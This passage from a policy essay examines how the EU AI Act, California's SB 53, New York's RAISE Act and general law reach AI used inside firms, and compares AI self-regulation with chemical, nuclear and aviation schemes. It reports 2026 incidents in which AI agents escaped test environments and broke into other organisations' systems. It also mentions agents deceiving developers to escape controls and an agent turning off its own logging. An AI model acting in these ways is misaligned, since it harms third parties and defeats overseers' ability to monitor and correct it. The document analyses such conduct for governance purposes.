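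Applying Article 2(8) requires an identifiable point at which testing ends and use begins, but developers often introduce a model into ordinary work gradually. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 4.6, which Pistillo cites, describes the company deploying several versions for provisional internal use during late-stage training, with more staff using them over time. A lawyer could defend almost any date in that period as the day the model entered service.

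### General-purpose models and the Code of Practice

The Act treats models and systems separately. A model is the trained network, and a system is the model plus the interface, tools and permissions that let it do something. Article 2 covers systems that a provider puts into service, but mentions general-purpose models only when a provider places them on the market. On a quick reading, a developer could run its best model internally for years without taking on any of the duties for models.

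Recital 97, in the preamble, closes most of that gap by counting a model as placed on the market when its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. A model with no tools or permissions can do little useful work, so Pistillo expects this rule to cover most internal use at frontier developers.

The recital also contains a defence. The duties for models do not apply if a company uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. A model that writes most of a company's product code would probably fail that test, as would one that helps decide whom to promote. The recital adds that models with "systemic risk" should always meet their obligations. The Act presumes such risk once a developer has used more than 10^25 computing operations to train a model, a level that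 frontier models have passed. The defence is therefore likely to help developers of smaller models more than the companies that worry regulators most. Still, a recital can guide the interpretation of a law but cannot override its articles, and a well-advised company would argue this in court.

The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, sets out how providers can meet these duties. Signing is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't sign must show compliance another way. The Code's safety chapter requires signatories to assess systemic risks throughout a model's life, including during development. The chapter lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of such risk. Signatories must send the AI Office a "Model Report" that describes how they have used the model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. They must also report serious incidents, including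 those involving models they never release.

Signatories have a good deal of discretion because they define their own risk tiers and decide which risks are acceptable. Kwon and Casper point out that a signatory could describe an internal setting as less risky and apply weaker safeguards there. The detailed Model Report is due only when a signatory places a model on the market, so for a purely internal model, Kwon and Casper expect the AI Office to see mainly the company's safety framework, which describes its procedures in general terms. If a court read the disputed paragraph of the preamble to mean that internal use can count as placing a model on the market, the report would arguably be due much earlier, and the AI Office could get test results as well as a description of how the company tests.

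### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act explicitly address internal use. Their main duties fall on large frontier developers, meaning those that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. New York's legislature first passed a tougher bill, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amendments that aligned most of it with California's text.

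Both laws define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so the public report that a company must issue when it deploys a new model does not cover a model that stays in house. Separate provisions cover internal use. The company's published safety framework must explain how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. The company must review its risk assessments when it decides to deploy a model or "use it extensively internally". It also sends the state confidential summaries of its assessments of internal use, normally every three months.

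| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Deadline if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Registration with the state | No | Yes, renewed every two years |
| Whistleblower rules in the act itself | Yes, for staff responsible for safety risks | No |
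| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

Neither law defines "extensively". Kwon and Casper note that it could refer to how long staff have used a model, how much they use it, how closely it is tied into other systems, or how far the company relies on its output. The choice matters because one agent that can change the training pipeline could have much larger consequences than a thousand employees summarising their email with a new model, even though it involves less use. Until a court or regulator settles the meaning, each developer can choose the reading that delays its review the longest.

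Kwon and Casper suggest triggers based on a system's function, such as whether the firm relies on it for important work, whether it can reach sensitive infrastructure, or whether it runs with reduced safeguards. These would fit the risk well, but the authorities would have to rely on the company's own account. A cap on the computing power a company may use to run a model before review would be easier to check, but the email summaries would then rank as the greater concern. It seems sensible to combine the two, using a computing limit to catch heavy use and a short list of dangerous permissions that require review regardless of volume.

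The incident rules set short deadlines but cover a narrow range of events. In California, a "critical safety incident" generally involves death, bodily injury or a catastrophe. It can also involve a model that deceives its developer to escape controls, if the episode shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. An agent that broke into another company's servers without injuring anyone might not qualify. The penalties are also modest. A $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue, whereas the AI Act allows the Commission to fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover.

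### Discrimination, data protection and negligence

Other laws apply to internal AI without mentioning it. Under US civil rights law, an employer can be liable for a selection method that disproportionately excludes a protected group, unless it can show that the method is related to the job. This applies even if the employer bought the method from a vendor, and the vendor may be liable as well. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal judge in California ruled in 2024 that a rejected applicant could sue the maker of a screening tool on the theory that it had acted as the employers' agent. In 2025, federal agencies largely stopped pursuing cases based on disproportionate effects, but applicants can still bring their own. Some places have added duties that make such claims easier to prove. Since October 2025, California has required employers to keep data from automated decision systems for four years,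 and New York City requires independent bias audits of certain hiring tools.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies when an organisation processes personal data, even if the software it uses is never put on the market. It restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect a person. In 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can be such a decision if the lender relies heavily on the score. The same reasoning may apply to a retailer that uses software to rank job applicants, if its recruiters rarely look past the top of the ranking. Data-protection authorities can demand documents and enter premises, powers they had well before the AI Act. However, their remit covers only personal data, and an AI agent that edits code or trains models may process very little of it.

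Negligence law requires people and firms to take reasonable care not to cause foreseeable harm. It could apply when a firm's AI agent damages a stranger's computer system. But the victim must prove that the firm was careless and that its carelessness caused the harm, which is difficult when the firm holds all the logs. American courts are also often reluctant to award damages for purely financial losses when the parties have no contract. And because industry practice on agents is still changing, a judge has few settled customs to compare a firm's conduct with. The firm's own written policy could serve as a standard instead, since a claimant can ask why the firm ignored it.

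The three example firms face very different sets of rules.

| Firm and system | AI Act | California and New York frontier laws | General law most likely to matter | How an authority might find out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retailer, hiring tool | Deployer of a high-risk system, with duties from December 2027 | None | Discrimination and data protection | An applicant complains |
| Retailer, purchasing agents | Within scope, but few duties | None | Contract | A supplier sues |
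| Software company, coding agents on an adapted early-access model | Few duties for the agents; most duties for the model stay with its developer | None | Contract and negligence | A customer reports a fault, or the developer tells the authority |
| Frontier developer, unreleased model for research | Probably covered once staff in the EU use it, but not during testing alone | Safety framework, risk review, quarterly summaries and incident reports | Negligence, public nuisance and consumer protection | The developer reports, an employee speaks up or a victim complains |

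The software company has few duties, even though its agents can do a lot. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a general-purpose model normally becomes a model provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training's computing power. Ordinary fine-tuning takes far less. The company also falls well below the training threshold in the two state laws. Under those laws, its supplier has "deployed" the model by giving it to a third party and must publish a report on it, but neither state requires a report on what the software company then does with the model. A powerful model can therefore lose most of its regulatory supervision when it moves from the company that built it to one that understands it less well.

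### Finding out what exists

Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem in enforcing laws on internal AI systems. An authority normally establishes that a law applies to a company, then demands information, then checks compliance. But to establish that a law applies to an internal model, the authority may need to know how much computing power went into the model, what the model can do and how staff use it. The company holds those facts, and the authority often cannot demand them until it has shown that the law applies.

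Kwon and Casper illustrate the difficulty with the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in September 2025. It would give the Department of Energy an unusually strong power to demand a developer's code, training data and model weights, but officials would have to know which company to ask. The bill's ban on deployment without compliance would apply only after a system left the developer's custody. A company could run a powerful model internally for years, and the department might hear of it only from an employee or when the model was released.

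New York's register solves part of this circular problem by making large developers identify themselves, but it does not show which models each company runs or what those models can do. The best-known developers are easy to find, and the difficulty with them is learning about a particular system. The circular problem matters more for a company that has grown quickly or prefers not to be noticed.

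The confidential summaries in California and New York are meant to help with that, but they omit the test data, the methods and the raw incident logs, and neither state can independently verify them. An official who reads that a company judges the risk from its coding agents to be low cannot tell whether the company tested them for two months or an afternoon. California also lets a developer replace the quarterly timetable with another "reasonable schedule" of its own. Uuk describes an open letter in which several civil-society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell urged the EU to build the capacity to verify companies' claims, such as the computing power that providers declare and the results of their evaluations.

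Even an honest and detailed summary goes out of date quickly. Suppose a developer assesses an internal agent in January, when the agent can read the company's code but not change it. In February the developer trains it further on that code and lets it edit experimental branches. In early March engineers connect it to other agents that can launch training runs. Nobody releases a new version, and each change looks small to the team that makes it. By the next summary, the agent has very different powers from those assessed in January. Kwon and Casper give a similar example and conclude that reports on fixed dates capture only one moment in a system that keeps changing. Both states also require companies to set criteria for when a modified model needs a new disclosure, but a company can write them so that no single change meets them.

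The EU's Code of Practice handles this better in principle. It requires providers to update a model's Model Report when its capabilities change materially, which it says can happen when the model gets access to more tools or more computing power at the time of use. The provider still judges which changes are material. A requirement to log every change in an agent's permissions would leave less room for judgement, because an inspector could later check how small changes had added up. Keeping such logs would add relatively little work for developers, who need to know what their agents can access anyway, but an authority would need staff who could interpret them.

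### Inspectors and trade secrets

Government supervision is much closer in the nuclear and pharmaceutical industries, where regulators see dangerous work before a product reaches the public. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps inspectors at nuclear plants, where they can see monitoring data in real time, as Kwon and Casper note. Pharmaceutical companies submit detailed trial protocols to the Food and Drug Administration before they test a new drug on people.

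Inspecting AI companies the same way would involve fewer sites, because there are far fewer frontier developers than nuclear plants, but other differences would make it harder. A plant's licence states in detail how it must run, so an inspector can check its operation against the licence. Internal AI models have no equivalent document. A reactor's design also stays much the same from year to year, while an inspector at an AI company might have to learn a new set of agents every month. The people best able to do the job could also earn far more by working for the company they inspect. Even without a detailed standard, an inspector could still confirm simple facts that outsiders now lack, such as which models are running, who can change their permissions and whether the monitoring is switched on.

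Companies have good reasons to resist disclosure. A frontier developer's training methods are very valuable, and a competitor could learn from evaluation results alone which approaches work. Government agencies suffer leaks and break-ins, and transparency laws can force them to release documents. An agency that held the technical details of several leading models would be an attractive target for foreign intelligence services. A disclosure rule could increase the risk it was supposed to reduce if a leak helped a less careful developer catch up.

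These objections are strongest against publication and against sending model weights to a government server. They are weaker against an inspector who reads logs on the company's premises and leaves with notes. Kwon and Casper point out that bank, nuclear and drug regulators already handle commercially sensitive information under confidentiality rules, although setting up secure facilities and finding qualified staff takes time. SB 53 exempts the developers' reports from California's public records law, so trade secrecy is a fairly weak reason to give the state only a summary.

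Until inspectors arrive, authorities depend heavily on employees to report problems. SB 53 forbids frontier developers to retaliate against staff who report a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act. Large developers must also offer an anonymous reporting channel and give whoever uses it monthly updates on the investigation. But these rules protect only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who notices that an agent has turned off its own logging may not qualify. California's general whistleblower law would still protect that engineer for reporting a suspected breach of the law, but not necessarily for reporting something dangerous but legal. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower rules, though New York's labour law already protects employees who report a substantial and specific danger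 to public safety.

The EU's AI Office has opened a whistleblower tool and a complaints tool, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Such tools cost little and can reveal things that no periodic report would contain. But they depend on a person who understands what they have seen and is willing to risk their career to report it. As agents take over more of the work, fewer people may be in a position to notice problems.

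### The Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

The AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. Mätzler reports that it sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk. In October the Commission sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents, in which their agents escaped test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office found these insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

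By late November the Commission had asked more questions. Uuk reports that it wanted to know how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. In early December Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could open that month or in January. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission would confirm only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

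The companies have a serious legal argument, made by several lawyers, that the Act's research exemption covers the incidents because they happened during testing. Article 2(8) exempts testing before a model enters service, and the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research and development before release. Article 2(8) does not exempt testing "in real world conditions", but the Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial outside the laboratory, so an agent that escapes onto the open internet does not meet the definition even though it is operating in the real world.

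People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. That argument would be strongest for a model that the company was already selling or its staff were already using for ordinary work, because the duty to assess and reduce systemic risk then applies throughout the model's life. For an experimental version that nobody had used outside a test, the lawyers' reading seems closer to the text. The outcome may therefore depend on facts about particular model versions that only the two companies know.

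If the exemption does apply, the Act constrains a model least at a stage when it may be highly capable and running without its usual safeguards. Legislators had a reason for the exemption, because developers discover dangerous abilities by testing, and a company that feared a fine for every alarming result might test less. A duty to contain tests securely would avoid this problem, since developers could still look for any ability as long as the model could not escape. Constantin reports that the AI Office's requests covered security, including whether models run in environments they cannot escape.

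### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The heading of the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, both far older than generative AI. Public nuisance covers conduct that unreasonably interferes with a whole community's safety or comfort, and courts can order a defendant to stop it. The unfair competition law prohibits deceptive business practices and allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, so the total depends greatly on how a court counts violations.

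California alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight, after assuring the public that such tests were strictly controlled. It also alleges that OpenAI deliberately left out safeguards that its public products have. OpenAI responded that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" (Stanciuc, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*). No court has yet ruled on the allegations. Nuisance law may be a poor fit, because it developed around problems such as blocked roads and polluted rivers, and a judge may doubt that an attack lasting two and a half days is a continuing danger to the public. The claim about misleading assurances is more conventional, because it depends on comparing what OpenAI told people with what it did and needs no new theory about AI.

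The suit supports the argument that general law already reaches internal AI, since the state could sue without a statute written for the purpose. It also shows how little an authority may learn even when it has legal powers and knows whom to ask. Bonta's office had served subpoenas, and according to the complaint, quoted in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026), OpenAI answered with some public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. The state says it still does not know the full number of incidents. This is one side's account, and companies often contest the breadth of a subpoena for legitimate reasons. But a developer can replace the models in question during the months that lawyers spend arguing.

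Hugging Face noticed the attack, and OpenAI has said that it learned what its agents had done only when Hugging Face told it days later. A rule that gives a company 15 days or 72 hours to report an incident cannot help while the company doesn't know about the incident. An attack on a well-run technology company leaves traces that somebody will probably find, but if the same agents had quietly altered files inside OpenAI, no outsider could have raised the alarm.

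## When self-regulation is legitimate and when it has worked

Because authorities see so little of the AI that firms use internally, firms' own rules will govern most of it for some time. Debates about whether to trust those rules often confuse legitimacy, which is whether a firm may rightly decide a matter, with effectiveness, which is whether its rules change what people do.

A rule can be effective without being legitimate, or the reverse. Suppose the retailer decides that its hiring tool may wrongly reject one in twenty good applicants who took time off to care for relatives, tests the tool every month, and never exceeds the limit. The rule works, but neither the applicants nor anyone they elected agreed to it. A trade association that gave consumer groups half the seats on its board would have a better claim to make rules, even if its members ignored them.

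The legal scholar Julia Black argued in 2008 that a regulator's legitimacy depends on whether people accept its claim to govern, and that different people accept it on different grounds. Some care about legal procedure or democratic control, others about fairness or results. A private rule-maker can satisfy investors with its results and still fail a rejected applicant who wants a hearing. But acceptance alone is a weak test for AI used inside firms, because people may raise no objection to an arrangement simply because they have never heard of it.

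### Seven conditions

Research on regulation points to seven conditions for relying on self-regulation: authority over the decision, rules specific enough that violations can be identified, outside verification, real consequences, disclosure, a say for the people affected, and a public backstop. Authority and a say for those affected matter mostly for legitimacy. Specific rules, verification and consequences matter mostly for effectiveness, and disclosure and a backstop matter for both. The retailer needs hardly any of these to govern the agent that ordered too many garden chairs, but they matter more as more of the harm falls outside the firm.

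A firm has *authority over a matter* if the risk is its own, if the people at risk have agreed to its decision, or if a public body has delegated the decision to it. In *Responsive Regulation*, Ayres and Braithwaite (1992) support delegating public tasks to firms, but only in part and with conditions. Under their "enforced self-regulation", each firm writes its own rules and a public body ratifies them. If the firm fails to enforce the rules, the public body does. California and New York follow this model only in part, since they require large developers to write risk plans but do not ratify them.

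*Rules specific enough to be broken* let people establish afterwards that a firm failed. For example, a log can show that an agent broke a rule against changing its own permissions, but it is hard to show that a firm broke a promise to test its agents thoroughly. A specific rule can still be wrong, and one tied to a particular tool may become useless when engineers replace that tool. But people can at least see when a specific rule fails and argue for a better one.

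In *outside verification*, someone the firm does not control gets access to the evidence and checks the firm's claims. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, conclude that self-regulation may need "informed outsiders". Without access, an outsider learns only what the firm chooses to reveal. Insiders with access have reasons to be lenient, and an auditor paid by the firm may share some of them.

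*Real consequences* leave a company worse off for breaking a rule than for keeping it. They can include expulsion, higher insurance premiums, lost customers or a fine. Trade associations often struggle to impose them, partly because antitrust law limits how competitors may punish one another. A public promise can also create legal liability. *Can Glasswing Stop the AI Backlash?* (2026), an essay on how AI companies could govern themselves jointly, notes that the US Federal Trade Commission can treat it as deception when a company joins a code and then ignores it. The Digital Advertising Alliance, an industry body built on this principle, has issued more than 120 compliance actions. But a company's lawyers will want any promise that could end up in court to be vague, so this liability works best when someone outside the company decides how detailed the promise must be.

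*Disclosure* lets people outside a scheme judge it. Without it, customers cannot tell a careful firm from a careless one, and the careful firm gets no reward for the money it spends on being careful. A firm can publish its rules and overall results and show the sensitive details only to a regulator.

*A voice for those affected* means that the people affected, or their representatives, can influence the rules. Ayres and Braithwaite worry that a regulator that cooperates closely with an industry may come to serve it, so they propose "tripartism", which gives citizens' groups a formal place alongside the two. In the full version of their proposal, a group sees the information the regulator sees, takes part in negotiations and can go to court if the regulator will not. A union or a disability charity could do this for job applicants. Representing the people affected by catastrophic risk is harder,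 because they include nearly everyone, and only an elected government has much of a claim to speak for them all.

A *public backstop* is a state authority that can step in when self-regulation fails. Much of the literature is about how such an authority should behave while self-regulation still seems to be working.

### Responsive and management-based regulation

Ayres and Braithwaite describe an enforcement pyramid, with persuasion at the bottom and the harshest penalties, such as loss of a licence, at the top. The regulator starts near the bottom, moves up if the firm does not cooperate, and moves back down once it does. Constant punishment would antagonise firms that meant to comply, but other firms would take advantage of a regulator that only used persuasion. They also argue that the harsher the penalty at the top, the less often a regulator will need it. On his website, Braithwaite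 explains that seeing that the regulator can escalate motivates people to solve problems cooperatively at the base.

The argument depends on the regulator finding out what firms do. If a company saves *c* by breaking a rule, a fine *F* deters it only when *p* × *F* is greater than *c*, where *p* is the chance of being caught and fined. At a 10% chance of a fine, California's maximum penalty of $1 million for breaking its frontier AI law has an expected cost of $100,000, less than many developers pay one engineer in a year. A much larger fine would help, as would an inspector who could read the logs. The strategy also assumes that the regulator and the firm will deal with each other repeatedly, so that the regulator can respond to bad behaviour next time, which makes it better suited to problems like a biased hiring tool than to an irreversible disaster.

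Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, consider what rules should require, whereas the pyramid concerns how to enforce them. They divide a firm's activity into planning, acting and output. A regulator can prescribe equipment or procedures at the acting stage, or limit an output such as pollution. Management-based regulation intervenes at the planning stage by requiring each firm to analyse its own hazards, write rules to control them and follow those rules. It is most useful when firms differ too much for one prescription to suit them all and when outputs are hard to measure. Both conditions apply to internal AI, because the retailer and the frontier developer run very different systems and nobody can directly measure a small chance of catastrophe.

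Food safety shows how the method works. American inspectors traditionally checked carcasses by sight and smell, which do not reveal most microbes. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture began requiring meat and poultry plants to analyse the hazards at every stage of production and identify the points where they could control them. For each point, the plant sets a limit, such as a minimum cooking temperature, decides how often to check it, and plans what to do if a batch fails. The department does not approve the plan in advance, but it can read all the records and take its own samples, so a plant cannot easily deny missing a limit it set. The department can also find a plant in violation for having an inadequate plan or for shipping contaminated food.

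American laws on frontier AI resemble the planning part of this system but lack its inspections and sampling. Even with these, AI regulators would have a harder task, because food scientists know what temperature kills salmonella, while nobody knows which test result would show that an agent can safely rewrite a training pipeline. Coglianese and Lazer warn that management-based regulation suffers when people disagree about what good management is. An authority could probably check whether a developer had followed its plan long before it could judge whether the plan was good.

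### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with an unfavourable view of the chemical industry rose from 40% to 58%. Polls showed that most people did not distinguish one company from another, so even well-run firms suffered for the failings of others. Nash, in a volume from the US National Academies, finds that trade associations have imposed environmental codes on their members only in industries the public distrusts.

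The Chemical Manufacturers Association launched its Responsible Care program in 1989 and made it a condition of membership. The program's codes contained more than 100 management practices but no emissions targets. One code required "ongoing reduction" of waste without saying how much, and King and Lenox point out that a company could have complied by using less office paper. Members assessed their own progress and sent the association a report signed by the chief executive. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and by the time of King and Lenox's study it had expelled nobody for poor performance.

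King and Lenox tested the programme with federal data on toxic emissions from 3,606 facilities, belonging to about 1,500 firms, between 1987 and 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then predicted each facility's emissions from its size, industry and the year, and measured how far actual emissions were above or below the prediction, so they could fairly compare a large pesticide plant with a small paint factory.

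Firms that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to be members of Responsible Care. After joining, members improved no faster than non-members. In the main models they improved more slowly, but that difference lost statistical significance when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms. Few firms joined or left during those years, so this second test had little data to rely on. The study is therefore weak evidence that Responsible Care slowed its members' improvement, but much better evidence that it did not speed it up.

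Toxic emissions from the whole industry fell by nearly half over the period, so a member could truthfully have advertised large reductions that it would have made anyway. Only the comparison with non-members showed the problem. That comparison has limits, because the programme may have drawn attention to non-members and pushed them to improve, and members may have reported their emissions more honestly. The study also did not measure accidents, which the codes were also meant to prevent.

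King and Lenox explain the result by opportunism. Poor performers can join to hide among better firms (adverse selection), and members can stop trying once they have joined (moral hazard). Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, adds free riding, since a better reputation for the industry also benefits firms that did nothing to earn it. Gunningham (1994), in *Policing Pollution*, had already identified collective-action problems in the programme.

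An industry representative quoted in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) said the industry had replaced the codes with a new management system and added a mandatory security programme with third-party verification. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, an article for the Tuck School of Business, King cites a federal report that credits the research with directly helping to improve the scheme.

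Frontier AI has far fewer firms than the chemical industry, so they should find it easier to monitor one another. But King and Lenox could show that the chemical industry's code was weak only because federal law required every large plant to report its emissions. No comparable record exists for AI used inside firms, so an equally weak AI code could last for years without anyone being able to prove that it made no difference.

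### The nuclear operators' institute

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is the best-known success. American utilities founded it in 1979, within months of the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. All the country's nuclear utilities belong to it and fund it. INPO inspects plants with teams that include experienced staff on loan from other utilities. It gives each plant a numerical grade, briefs the utility's chief executive and relies on other chief executives to press those whose plants do badly. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences, in *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies*, attributes much of INPO's effectiveness to dealing separately with workers, managers and executives.

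Rees (1994), in *Hostages of Each Other*, drew on well over a hundred interviews and judged INPO a surprising success. The title refers to the utilities' common fate, since an accident at the worst plant could turn the public against all of them. Devanney, a commentator on nuclear power, adds that American nuclear plants in effect insure one another under the Price-Anderson Act, and that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. Devanney regards INPO's inspectors as far better than the government's and stresses that no law created INPO, though a law, the Price-Anderson Act, did give each utility a direct stake in how carefully the others ran their reactors.

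The government also mattered because INPO could involve the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Rees, cited by King and Lenox, describes as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO twice shared its assessment of a plant with the commission, and in one of those cases the commission inspected the plant and ordered it to shut down.

It is hard to say how much safer INPO itself made nuclear power. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* notes that the accident also led to more regulation and stricter enforcement. Every American nuclear utility joined INPO, so there are no non-members to compare them with, as there were in the chemical industry. State oversight is not a simple explanation either, since POGO, a watchdog group, complained in the 1990s that the commission had not verified 389 high-priority safety improvements that operators said they had made.

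A lack of accidents is also weak evidence of safety. Wallace (2011) says in *Creation of Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO)* that the industry had run reactors for 400 reactor-years without a major event before Three Mile Island. By a standard statistical rule, a record of no events in *n* reactor-years is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3/*n*. For 400 reactor-years, that upper limit is 0.75% per reactor per year, or one major accident every 16 months in a country with 100 reactors. Frontier developers have run large numbers of autonomous agents for a much shorter time, so the absence of a catastrophe so far is similarly weak evidence that their controls work.

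Ellis (2015), in *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry*, asks why other industries cannot copy INPO. Ellis used to run INPO and has every reason to admire it, so the list of obstacles is more persuasive. The utilities shared one transforming crisis, served separate regions with little competition, used nearly identical technology and had no trade secrets to protect. Frontier developers compete for the same customers and guard their methods closely. The break-ins of 2026 alarmed regulators but did not threaten every developer with ruin the way Three Mile Island threatened every utility.

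A law could create some of that common interest deliberately. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of the field, reports that some researchers already look to nuclear liability rules, which often direct all claims to the operator and require insurance. If frontier developers had to share the cost of one another's disasters, each would want to know what the others were running. They would also need a safe way to find out, because inspectors lent by a rival would see what an AI company most wants to keep from its competitors.

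### Airlines and their regulator

In 1998 airlines, aircraft manufacturers, pilots' unions and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team. According to AVweb's *Making GA Safety Policy*, the team grew out of a plan to use shared data to find the precursors of accidents and deal with them without new regulation. Pilots and mechanics also report problems voluntarily. If a pilot admits to nearly landing on the wrong runway, for example, investigators have a chance to fix the lighting before there is a fatal accident.

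The US road-safety agency, NHTSA (2016), reports that the risk of death in commercial aviation fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008. It credits the team's work "along with new aircraft, regulations, and other activities", so nobody can attribute the whole improvement to voluntary cooperation. The FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* (2018) reports that deaths per 100 million passengers fell by 95% over 20 years.

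Nearly three months after the FAA published that figure, a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia, and another crashed in Ethiopia the following March. The two crashes killed 346 people. The FAA had delegated much of the work of certifying the aircraft to Boeing's own employees, and congressional investigators later criticised the agency's oversight. Neither airline was American, so the deaths do not appear in American statistics. Sharing safety data among airlines seems to have worked much better than letting a manufacturer under commercial pressure help approve its own design.

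Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025), in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, draw four lessons for AI from aviation and four from nuclear power. They conclude that voluntary schemes can help by using developers' expertise and resources, and they make recommendations to industry bodies and national regulators. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) describes aviation as a useful but imperfect model, because AI capabilities change quickly and experts disagree more about what to measure in AI than about airworthiness. Plane crashes are also harder to hide than many failures inside an AI company.

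The three schemes met the seven conditions to very different degrees.

| Condition | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO | Commercial Aviation Safety Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Members decided about pollution that affected their neighbours | Works alongside federal licensing | Shared with the FAA |
| Specific rules | No emission targets | Detailed standards and numerical grades | Agreed safety measures |
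| Outside verification | None required | INPO's teams and federal inspectors | FAA oversight of airlines |
| Real consequences | No expulsions | Peer pressure, insurance and a possible federal shutdown | The FAA can penalise airlines separately |
| Disclosure | Emissions public, but only because of federal law | Ratings confidential | Data shared mainly between industry and regulator |
| Voice for those affected | Some local consultation | Utilities only | Pilots' unions |
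| Public backstop | Environmental law, with no formal link to the code | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | FAA |

Three cases cannot show which condition matters most, because the two more successful schemes each had verification, consequences and a strong regulator. But INPO's record suggests that a scheme can change conduct without much public disclosure or any voice for local residents. Secrecy may even help, if plant managers speak more frankly when they know their answers won't be made public. Still, a secretive group of utilities would have little right to decide alone how much radiation risk a town should bear. INPO never had to claim that right, because a public commission licensed the reactors.

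### Which firms keep their promises

Evidence from a larger number of workplaces supports the emphasis on a strong regulator. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied American industrial facilities under the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003 and asked when a commitment to self-regulate led to better compliance. Facilities were more likely to follow through if regulators closely watched them and their competitors. But they were less likely to do so if they had committed under an explicit threat of sanctions or already had a poor record.

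This can be reconciled with Ayres and Braithwaite, who want firms to know that the regulator can impose severe penalties, if the regulator keeps that power in the background. A manager who promises reform soon after receiving a threatening letter may only want to end the threat, whereas regular inspections give every manager a reason to keep a promise made freely. The study cannot completely rule out other differences between the facilities as an explanation, but its results count against using self-regulation to reform the worst firms.

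These findings are discouraging for AI. Developers have made many of their commitments while legislators were considering binding rules, and almost nobody outside the companies monitors their internal use of AI. A regulator could increase outside monitoring more easily than it could change when developers make commitments.

### The case for and the case against

Supporters of self-regulation can fairly argue that a firm's own rules reach places the law cannot. An inspector might visit once a month, while a control built into an agent's software can check every command at any hour. The firm's engineers know which permissions are dangerous and can change a setting in an afternoon, whereas the AI Act took years to pass. An essay in City Journal, the magazine of a free-market think tank, quotes the law professor Aram Gavoor's complaint that "regulatory text ages faster than the technology it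 purports to discipline". Coglianese and Lazer note that staff may also follow rules more willingly when their own organisation wrote them.

Gunningham and Rees (1997) argue that scholars dismissed industry self-regulation too early, partly because economists focused on individuals rather than groups. An industry can develop its own morality, so that a plant manager feels ashamed of a bad inspection in front of people who know how the job should be done. A government fine may not have that effect, particularly if the company has already budgeted for it.

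Speed is a less reliable advantage than it seems, because a company that can tighten a rule in an afternoon can loosen it just as fast. The company also keeps all the profit from a shortcut but bears only part of the harm. King and Lenox observe that the chemical industry organised itself to protect its reputation. A trade association can do that by changing what people think of the pollution instead of reducing it. Fishermen who agree to limit their catch are in a different position, because they will have nothing to sell if the fish run out.

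The people at risk have also not given the firm a mandate. A developer may know better than anyone how likely its agents are to escape, but that knowledge does not give it the right to impose the risk on other people. Similarly, a surgeon knows the odds of an operation far better than the patient does but still needs the patient's consent.

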